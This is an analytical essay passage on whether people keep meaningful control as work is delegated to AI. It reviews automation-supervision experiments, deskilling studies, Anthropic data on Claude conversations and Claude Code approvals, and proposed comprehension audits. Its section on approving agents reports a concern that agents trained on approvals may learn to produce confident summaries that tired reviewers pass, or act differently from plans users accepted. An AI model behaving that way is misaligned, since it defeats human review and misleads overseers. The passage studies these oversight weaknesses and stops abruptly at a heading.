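Paternalism means overriding or steering someone's choice for her own benefit. A competent adult may refuse an operation that would probably save her, and doctors generally accept her refusal even when they are sure she is wrong. Better judgement therefore does not automatically give anyone the right to decide. This reasoning is strongest for choices that mainly affect the person who makes them. It gives little support to a minister who insists on human ambulance dispatchers, because the patients are the ones harmed by worse dispatching.

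*Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* (Hofmann, 2026) describes how AI can act paternalistically without openly overriding anyone. On a standard account, a person's choice is her own if she understands it, is competent to make it and makes it voluntarily. AI can help with all three, for instance by explaining options she didn't know about. It can also steer her by the order in which it presents options, or take over a task so often that she forgets how to do it. Hofmann gives the example of a town where people can claim public benefits only through an AI scheduling system, so they have to accept conditions they object to. He also describes a hospital scheduling system that maximises the number of patients seen, which puts pressure on doctors to spend less time talking and gives patients less chance to share in decisions about their treatment.

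Hofmann chose his examples to illustrate mechanisms, so they don't show how common such steering is. But they show a weak point in Sætra's arrangement, which relies on people to choose the values that the machines serve. If the machines have shaped what people want, the choice of values is no longer an independent check. Citizens could vote every year on the government's aims and, without noticing, approve aims they had picked up from the software.

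### Control without controlling the machines

Chin and colleagues think much of the debate is about the wrong question, because people care mainly about things like food and friendship, and only incidentally about commanding machines. They define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, so people could keep control of what matters to them without directly controlling AI. A shepherd, for example, controls his flock through his dog, without commanding or even chasing each sheep. People can also lose control because AI disrupts something they depend on, even if the AI gains no control itself.

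Under this definition, people do not control an outcome that would happen whatever they did, such as the sunrise. Asimov's benevolent machines feed everyone whether or not people follow the machines' instructions, so people have about as little control over their food supply as over the sunrise. Chin and colleagues also require that people can change their goals, notice and respond to what is happening, deal with disturbances, and keep the parts of the system working towards the same ends.

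Klarna wanted quick service and satisfied customers, and did not need to control each answer its assistant gave. The assistant reportedly did the work of 700 people, and Klarna cut back its hiring. When unusual cases went badly, the company lost control of its service quality for a while. It regained control because customers complained, executives could recognise bad service, and it could still hire people. Chin and colleagues would count this as a recoverable failure, the kind they think organisations should plan for.

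Suppose the assistant works well for fifteen years. Nobody has worked in a call centre for a decade, and another AI system compiles the customer satisfaction reports. Klarna still gets what it wants, so from the outside it seems to be in control. If its executives then wanted a different kind of service, they might have nobody who could provide it and no independent way to tell whether the software was providing it. By Chin and colleagues' requirements, Klarna would have lost control years earlier, when it lost the ability to change its goals, though its results would not have shown this.

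The proposal therefore helps show which kinds of delegation are harmless, such as letting software word a reply. The four conditions of reversibility are still needed, because people must be able to set a new goal and achieve it. Chin and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach does not cover hypothetical AI that could completely undermine human oversight.

### The long reflection

If someone has to choose what counts as better, humanity might want to think carefully before making the choice permanent. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, and then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best. He calls this second stage the long reflection. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) describes a similar state, in which people are safe from catastrophe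 and can debate what a good life and a flourishing society would be. MacAskill doubts this will fully happen, but thinks societies could get closer to it by keeping options open and allowing many different ways of living.

A long reflection would go much further than present proposals to pause AI, since it would cover any irreversible step and might last for centuries. People would not have to make every decision in the meantime. Machines could dispatch ambulances, for example, as long as people could change the arrangement later.

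The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that the long reflection was a bad idea because stopping every group from taking irreversible steps would require something close to a global government, which might never give up its power. MacAskill calls a version of this problem the lock-in paradox, because people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values. A rule that only protects the freedom to change course is safer than one that fixes an outcome, but whoever enforces it could still abuse their power.

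Waiting a few centuries would also harm people who die in that time of diseases that a bolder civilisation might have cured. Ord can reply that a few centuries are very little compared with the billions of years humanity might have ahead of it, but this is not much comfort to those people. The amount of harm depends on which steps count as irreversible. A ban on launching self-copying spacecraft would harm hardly anyone alive today, while a ban on all powerful AI could lead to many deaths if AI would have sped up medicine.

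Reflection also might not lead to agreement. People have debated the good life for more than two thousand years, and they might finish a long reflection as divided as they began. They would also do much of their thinking with the help of AI, so the influence that Hofmann describes could affect their conclusions.

Chin and colleagues suggest a less ambitious alternative. They note that humanity has usually changed its goals slowly enough to see whether the new ones worked. In their example, Christianity spread in third-century Rome partly because Christians cared for plague victims whom others abandoned, and more of the sick survived. They therefore see the slowness of bodies like the United Nations as a possible advantage when AI influences humanity's goals. People would have to be able to abandon a goal that turned out badly, but they would not need a world government or a final answer.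 This approach would be of little use if AI changed the world faster than anyone could see the results.

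## Experiments on how people supervise reliable machines

People can abandon a goal that has turned out badly only if someone notices the problem and can still do the work that machines have taken over. Psychologists and economists can test both abilities by giving people a machine, arranging for it to fail or disappear, and measuring what happens next.

### Missing a machine's failures

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), a report for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues gave 24 adults a simplified flight simulation. Participants tracked a target with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Participants had to catch any faults the software missed. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. For one group, the software's reliability was constant, at either 14 or 9 of the 16 faults caught. For the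 other group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

After 40 minutes, the participants whose software varied in reliability were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. Those whose software had constant reliability did significantly worse from the second ten-minute block onwards. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, this second group improved but never caught up.

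It made no significant difference whether the constant software caught 14 faults or 9, which surprised the researchers. Participants apparently relaxed because the software performed consistently, even if it performed poorly. But each of these subgroups was tiny, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The instructions also told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel while supervising the software, so some of their inattention may have come from following those instructions.

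Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported in 1993 that people whose only task was to monitor the gauges caught failures very efficiently, whether the software's reliability varied or stayed constant. People with several tasks move their attention away from the one that seems to be running well without them, which is a different problem from the boredom that Bainbridge described. A loan officer who approves the software's decisions between phone calls is in much the same position.

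People must also take over once they notice a failure. In another experiment in the 1992 report, participants who resumed a task after ten minutes of automation performed about as well as before. A larger study, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), found that people performed modestly worse after automation. In that study, 204 students controlled simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half the students, software resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students judged whether the aircraft would pass too close. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

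Students with the fuller automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve aircraft conflicts that the software had missed. That delay could matter a great deal in air traffic control, though it would hardly matter at a bank. The students still resolved about the same share of these conflicts, and they raised fewer false alarms.

Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes how tired and busy they were and how much they trusted the software. Students were more likely to catch a missed conflict when they trusted the software more than they usually did. In an earlier study by the same group, rising trust made people slower to respond. Trust may be harmless, or even useful, if it comes from knowing what the machine can and cannot do.

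### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In Dell'Acqua's model, a reviewer makes less effort when the machine is good. He tested the model on 181 freelance recruiters doing fairly ordinary work, whom he paid their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, based only on whether the candidate's mathematical ability was above a set level. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that measured adults' skills, so he knew the right answers.

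Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or 100 per cent of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each decision. The results below cover the other 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The accuracy and time figures are the averages for recruiters without AI plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effects.

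| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

The recruiters with the weaker AI spent much more time on each application than those with the 85 per cent AI, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that they also made better decisions is weak. They were one percentage point more accurate, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for their confidence, they scored about 0.2 points higher, which is a borderline result (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and initial accuracy).

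The results in the table don't quite fit Dell'Acqua's description of the recruiters with the better AI as falling asleep at the wheel. Those recruiters spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, so the weak AI seems to have made people work harder, while the better one left their effort roughly unchanged. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 85 per cent of the time instead of 74. They lost about ten points by overruling the AI when it was right. The recruiters with the perfect AI lost even more, although Dell'Acqua had told them that it was right in over 99 per cent of cases.

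The experiment therefore concerns people who trust a machine too little at least as much as people who trust it too much. An employer who considered only accuracy would conclude from it that the machine should decide without the recruiters.

The perfect AI raised the accuracy of recruiters who reported considerable experience in the field by 10.9 points, and that of the others by 16.8. The weak AI raised the accuracy of experienced recruiters by 3.1 points and that of the others by 0.4, but these two estimates are too imprecise to be confident that they differ. Dell'Acqua's interpretation is that experienced people keep thinking for themselves, which helps if the machine often errs and hurts if it doesn't. This habit lowers accuracy while a reliable machine is working well, but an employer would want someone to have it if the machine stopped working well.

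### Whether a person adds anything

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different kinds of test, they used a standardised measure called Hedges' $g$:

$$g=J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{together}}-\bar{x}_{\text{better alone}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the average score of people working with AI, minus the average score of either the people or the AI alone, whichever was higher. The denominator $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $J$ is a correction factor for small samples, slightly below 1. If scores on a test had a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of −0.23 would mean a loss of 2.3 points.

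Overall, across 370 comparisons, people and AI together did much better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64) but somewhat worse than the better of the two alone ($g$ = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). AI usually helped people, but an organisation that cared only about performance would often have done better to use one or the other alone.

People and AI working together did better than either alone when people were the better of the two ($g$ = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g$ = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent.

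In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. That person can improve on the AI only by overruling it when it is wrong, and does harm by overruling it when it is right. With the birds, overruling corrected 17 more answers per hundred pictures than it made wrong. With the hotel reviews, it made four more answers per hundred wrong than it corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the machine has made a mistake, while those who are worse at it than the machine lack the knowledge to correct it, which is the problem Bainbridge called an "impossible task".

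As AI improves, more tasks will presumably become like the hotel reviews. Organisations will then have a reason to remove the person besides saving her salary. The meta-analysis supports this only indirectly, because it compares different tasks instead of following one task while the AI got better. The results also varied enormously between experiments. Most experiments concerned choices between fixed options, where $g$ was −0.27. When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, $g$ was 0.19, but this estimate comes from only 34 comparisons and the true effect could be zero. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few can have involved language models like those people use now.

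Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the conclusion is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, they reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical experiment had one session, 30 cases and no practice. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants found out whether they had been right.

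With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone ($g$ = 0.12), and without feedback they did slightly worse ($g$ = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a $g$ of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may be persuasive whether or not the answer is right, so people may need to see some outcomes before they can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

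None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative. They also examined three studies with records of individual cases and found that participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had the information to do so. This improves accuracy by teaching people to defer, so feedback on a machine that is nearly always right would probably teach them to defer nearly always.

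### Accepting wrong answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that used a language model and harder questions. The 1,886 questions tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading long texts and detecting deception. Over 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered them. On the main test set, the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time and a majority vote of the participants was right 49.9 per cent of the time.

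The researchers then tried rules for choosing between the model's answer and the people's answer, based on how confident each was. The best rule reached 69.3 per cent, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so even a perfect rule would have reached only about 78 per cent. The rules fell well short of this because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a reviewer can concentrate on the cases where the machine reports doubt. That strategy would have failed here on the questions most relevant to safety.

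Xu and colleagues also showed participants the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, for the questions it was least confident about. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's own 37.7. Most of the improvement came from questions the model had got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points where the model was wrong, which could be due to chance. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. They were not experts in the subjects, and experts might have caught more of the mistakes.

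Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer uncritically. They distinguish it from using a calculator to do a sum, where the person still directs the reasoning. Their paper *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) describes three experiments with 1,372 participants, using puzzles adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

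Participants could consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, participants' accuracy was 25 points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after its mistakes.

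According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 485 participants in the second experiment had only 30 seconds per puzzle, and the third experiment tested payment and immediate feedback with 450 participants. Shaw and Nave report that a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy in all these conditions. People who trusted AI more surrendered more often, while those who enjoy thinking hard or did well on reasoning tests surrendered less.

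People can still gain on average by surrendering to the chatbot. If the two effects were the same size at every level of reliability, people would gain as long as the chatbot was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. With one that was right 99 times in 100, they would gain nearly 25 points. So the experiments don't show that relying on a good chatbot is foolish. The effect on confidence is more worrying, because people who feel surer after a wrong answer have little reason to look for the mistake. Another study, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), found that people with AI advice are less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded.

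### Skill and persistence after the help stops

People may also become worse at working alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with fractions or reading questions. The researchers had given it the fraction problems and their solutions, so participants could get a solution by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes at most, the researchers removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone did three final problems alone.

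| Final problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, but participants who were bad at fractions could reach three with the AI's help. The second experiment instead screened people with a test they took before they had the AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer significant, though it reappeared with the reading questions.

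It is unclear how much of this is lost ability and how much is annoyance. Participants got the same pay whether or not they solved anything, and some had just lost a tool that did the work for them. In the second experiment, the other group also had a sidebar that was removed at the same point, but it contained only solutions they had already seen, so losing it can't have bothered them much.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with access said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had the AI. However, participants chose how to use it. Those who had access but did not use it solved 89 per cent, far more than the group without access, probably because more capable or more determined people chose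 not to use it. Such people may also have been more likely to ask for hints than for answers.

Other randomised studies found similar effects over longer periods. Liu and colleagues cite Bastani and colleagues (2025), who found that high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, although a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. In another trial they cite, undergraduates who used AI for coursework retained less. A small study by Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant understood it less well afterwards and were not significantly faster on average, but some who used the assistant to ask questions about the code still learned well.

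These losses could make delegation harder to reverse, but a ten-minute experiment can't show that they last. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect would persist until the next day. Learners may also be harmed more than experts. A loan officer with twenty years of practice could lose some skill and regain it, while a trainee who has always had the software may never acquire it.

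### Designs that keep people thinking

Better design can reduce some of these problems. One easy remedy is to have people give their own answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared this and similar "cognitive forcing" designs, such as making people wait for the recommendation, with showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but participants gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most, so a software company that depends on satisfied users has little reason to adopt them.

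The wording of a prompt can matter too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several kinds of prompt on people judging an AI's responses in a writing task. The group whose prompt concerned assumptions judged least accurately. People more inclined to consider other points of view also did worse, so more reflection isn't always better. Reflection may lead people to find fault with good answers, much as experienced recruiters overruled a perfect AI.

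Another approach is to ask people only about the parts of a task where they are likely to help. Xu and colleagues had the model split each question into smaller ones, answer those it was confident about and pass the rest to people. On the questions where the model had been least confident, this raised people's accuracy by 25 points for long texts and 10 points for fact-checking, and people didn't show the same tendency to accept the model's mistakes. These figures come from small numbers of questions, and accuracy fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science.

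Splitting the questions did not help participants detect deception. They were supposed to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, but when the conversation was about gardening, the model divided it into questions about gardening, and no one was asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. If a machine chooses the questions, people can answer all of them and still have no say in what matters.

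Feedback is probably the best-supported remedy for misplaced trust, despite the weaknesses in Berger and colleagues' evidence, but it works only if someone finds out the right answer reasonably soon. A radiologist may learn within weeks what a biopsy showed, but when a decision's effects take decades to appear, feedback would come too late to train anyone.

The 1992 flight simulation suggests that supervisors stay alert if the machine's reliability varies. A bank would not let its software make real mistakes to keep its staff attentive, but it could plant false ones and remove them before they did harm. Airport security services already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Planted errors would address the rarity of real ones more directly than a bonus for each mistake found, because the officer would find one every few hours instead of every few weeks. But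 they would have to resemble real errors, and the bank could not plant kinds of error that nobody had thought of.

### Rare mistakes and changed goals

The machines in these experiments fail far more often than a reliable machine would, because sessions are too short to study rare mistakes. Suppose an AI made one mistake in 500 cases and each participant saw 30 cases, the typical number in the experiments that Berger and colleagues reviewed. About 94 per cent of participants would never see a mistake, and the researcher would learn almost nothing about how people respond to one. The experiments therefore mostly involve people supervising mediocre machines, though a few use perfect ones. Evidence about machines between these two levels has to come from models or from records of systems in use.

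In nearly all of these tasks, the researcher knew the right answer, and participants scored well by agreeing with it. This makes accuracy easy to measure but leaves out most of what effective influence means, because no participant could reject the standard. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had to judge candidates on mathematics alone. A recruiter who thought the job also called for patience could not act on that view, with or without an AI.

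An experiment could come closer by changing the goal halfway through. After twenty applications, the recruiters might learn that the employer now cared most about languages, while their AI kept recommending mathematicians. Researchers could then measure how many recruiters noticed the mismatch, how long they took, and whether those with the most accurate AI were the slowest to adjust. This would still test only individuals. A bank's directors have to work through departments, contracts and regulators to change what the bank does, and a short experiment can't reproduce those.

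## What records of AI in daily use show

Unlike experiments, records of AI in ordinary use cover people who choose their own goals, have something at stake and keep using the same system for months. But these people were not randomly assigned to use the AI, so it is much harder to tell what the AI caused. The companies that sell the AI also own much of the data.

### Conversations with a chatbot

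*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. It calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the study mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could have one of these effects. For example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion, tell her whether she is a good person, or script every message she sends to her boyfriend.

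Another Claude model rated each conversation's potential for distorting beliefs, value judgements or actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for distorting beliefs was severe in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorting value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Milder cases were much more common. At least 13,172 conversations, about nine in every thousand, had moderate or severe potential for distorting actions. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

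Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user coming back to say she regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. These figures are probably underestimates, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

To study the trend, they used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Anthropic had released new models shortly before June, but the rise took several months, and the kind of users who leave ratings may have changed. For instance, if better models make fewer obvious mistakes for users to complain about, emotional conversations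 will make up a larger share of the rated conversations even if they are no more common overall.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and also to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average only when the conversation contained signs, often including regret, that users had acted or judged against their own values. This fits Oberman's assumption that people who rely on an adviser also approve of it more, although Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations rather than following people over time. They also tested a preference model, which companies use in training chatbots to predict what people will like. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, it neither favoured such answers much nor discouraged them.

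Anthropic was studying its own product. Two of the four authors worked there when the paper came out, and Claude did the rating. The company had a reason to prefer low numbers, although it published some unflattering ones, along with the rating instructions so that other developers could run the same analysis. The two outside authors had earlier helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*, which may have inclined them towards higher numbers. Apart from any bias, it would be a mistake to rely heavily on the exact rates, because Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale that includes calling a moderate case severe.

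The definition deliberately leaves out most deskilling. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost no empowerment. That is reasonable for one person's daily life, but by the same definition, the staff of a bank where nobody could judge a loan any more would also have lost none, as long as the software gave them accurate information and did what they wanted. The study is therefore good evidence about how often a chatbot might mislead or steer people, but very little evidence about whether they could manage without it.

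### AI's share of the work

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its own work it delegates. In an October 2026 securities filing, it reported that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code the company's staff contributed in September. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that the gain in productivity is unclear. According to the filing, they shipped over 45 times as much as in 2024 in the third quarter. Engineers are unlikely to have achieved more than five times as much as they had three months earlier, so the amount of code is probably a poor measure of what they got done.

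The figures for research are lower but have risen quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based this estimate on Claude's own ratings. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote the definition of "leads", which is that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. They point out that a person could do all this without understanding the work.

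METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, has examined whether this speeds up research. With access to Anthropic's internal data, it estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times, and it attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. Most of this came from AI helping researchers. AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so others cannot check much of the reasoning.

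None of these figures measures influence. The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense. A researcher who can describe an experiment at breakfast and have results by lunch may have more effective influence over her project than one who spends a week writing the program. Another researcher might accept whatever experiment the AI suggests, yet the share of AI-written code would be the same for both AI users. The post contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an AI and picks from its output, which is closer to curating.

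The post suggests that researchers could get better measures by testing whether people can predict what a system will do, asking them whether they feel disempowered, or sending them cases they ought to reject and seeing whether they approve them anyway. Each has weaknesses. A commenter objected that planted cases mainly reveal failures the testers expected and miss institutional problems, such as managers who notice a fault but do nothing for fear of liability. Asking people is not very reliable either. METR's (2026) review of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February found that a survey of how staff used the company's models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Users who had adopted false beliefs from Claude were also pleased with their conversations, so people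 who have lost influence may not report it.

### Approving what software agents do

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands. For a long time, users had to approve each action by default, so records of its use show how people behave as the human in the loop.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission to act, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with these requests switched off. But when the agent presented a plan, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. They seem to have treated most requests as a formality and used their influence where they thought it mattered.

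*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, examines how experience changes the way people supervise agents. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with at least 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent. They appear to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble, which may well be a better use of their attention.

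Other readings are possible. The Greek Courier (2026), which reposted the study, includes Anthropic's caveat that some people may have changed a default setting that never suited them. People who disliked the agent also presumably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group differs from the beginners in more than experience. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, but the average alone isn't enough to tell whether the agent needed less correction or the staff paid less attention.

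In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Users face so many requests for approval that they stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The paper also cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automatic tests. This makes it less reassuring that users reject 39 per cent of plans, because an agent may not follow a plan they have read carefully and accepted. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if a company counts each approval as a success and trains its agents on the results, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people approve quickly.

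*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It answers that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent acts. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, however, which suggests that some people do adapt. The work is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from experiments and developers' accounts of their own fatigue, so it makes a better case that the problem exists than that it is getting worse.

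Interviews suggest that people often reduce their supervision on purpose. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of AI, mostly students and young professionals. They checked its work less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when it had done well before. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Another admitted that their skills had become rusty because they used AI to generate all their code. Some knew at the time that they were not really checking, and others realised it only afterwards. Interviewees said they could have a long exchange with an agent without paying attention, because they could keep typing "this did not work, fix this" without thinking about what it was doing. In a later experiment by the same researchers, programmers often missed hidden defects while feeling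 confident.

Anthropic tested how well human approval catches dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so adding human approval to the check would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6 per cent.

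The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers who might lose their own files would probably be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since fewer interruptions make its product more useful. In August 2026 it began making the automatic check the default for many Claude Code users, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The programmer Simon Willison says he was told that almost everyone at Anthropic already used the automatic check.

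On this evidence, replacing the approvals was probably sensible. But the automatic check is designed to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It does not assess whether the agent is building what the user wants. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, though they will have less practice at it than before.

### Testing whether anyone understands the work

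The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of the same strain in open-source AI projects, where reviews are public. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human review comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their earlier level for code written with AI, and to 46 per cent for code with no detected AI use.

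Reviewers may be working as hard as ever but spreading their attention over more code, which could explain the drop in comments per line. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor who showed signs of using AI came to submit about three times as much code. With comments per line at 36 per cent of their earlier level, that implies slightly more comments in total, though the calculation is rough because it combines a median with a pooled average. The data also cannot rule out that AI-written code needs fewer comments per line.

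Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies use comprehension audits to check whether their staff still understand what they approve. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and summon the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, they would have to explain without AI assistance how the work functions and why they designed it that way. They would not have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can. If they failed, the company would have to halt any release that depended on the work until they understood it.

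The auditors could not examine everything, so they would take samples. If a share $f$ of all work would fail, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, 17 audits would have a 58 per cent chance, and reaching 99 per cent would take 90 audits. Random audits would therefore detect a general loss of understanding with fairly few checks, but could easily miss one neglected team.

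No company has tried this yet. Staff might cram, and auditors who depend on a company for access or income might be lenient. Competition is a more serious obstacle, because a company that waited for its people to understand everything would lose some of the speed it gets from AI. Still, these audits would measure how well people understand a system, which the share of code written by AI does not. Understanding a system is one of the things people need to change its direction, though an audit would not show whether they could do the work themselves.

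### Endoscopists and Go players

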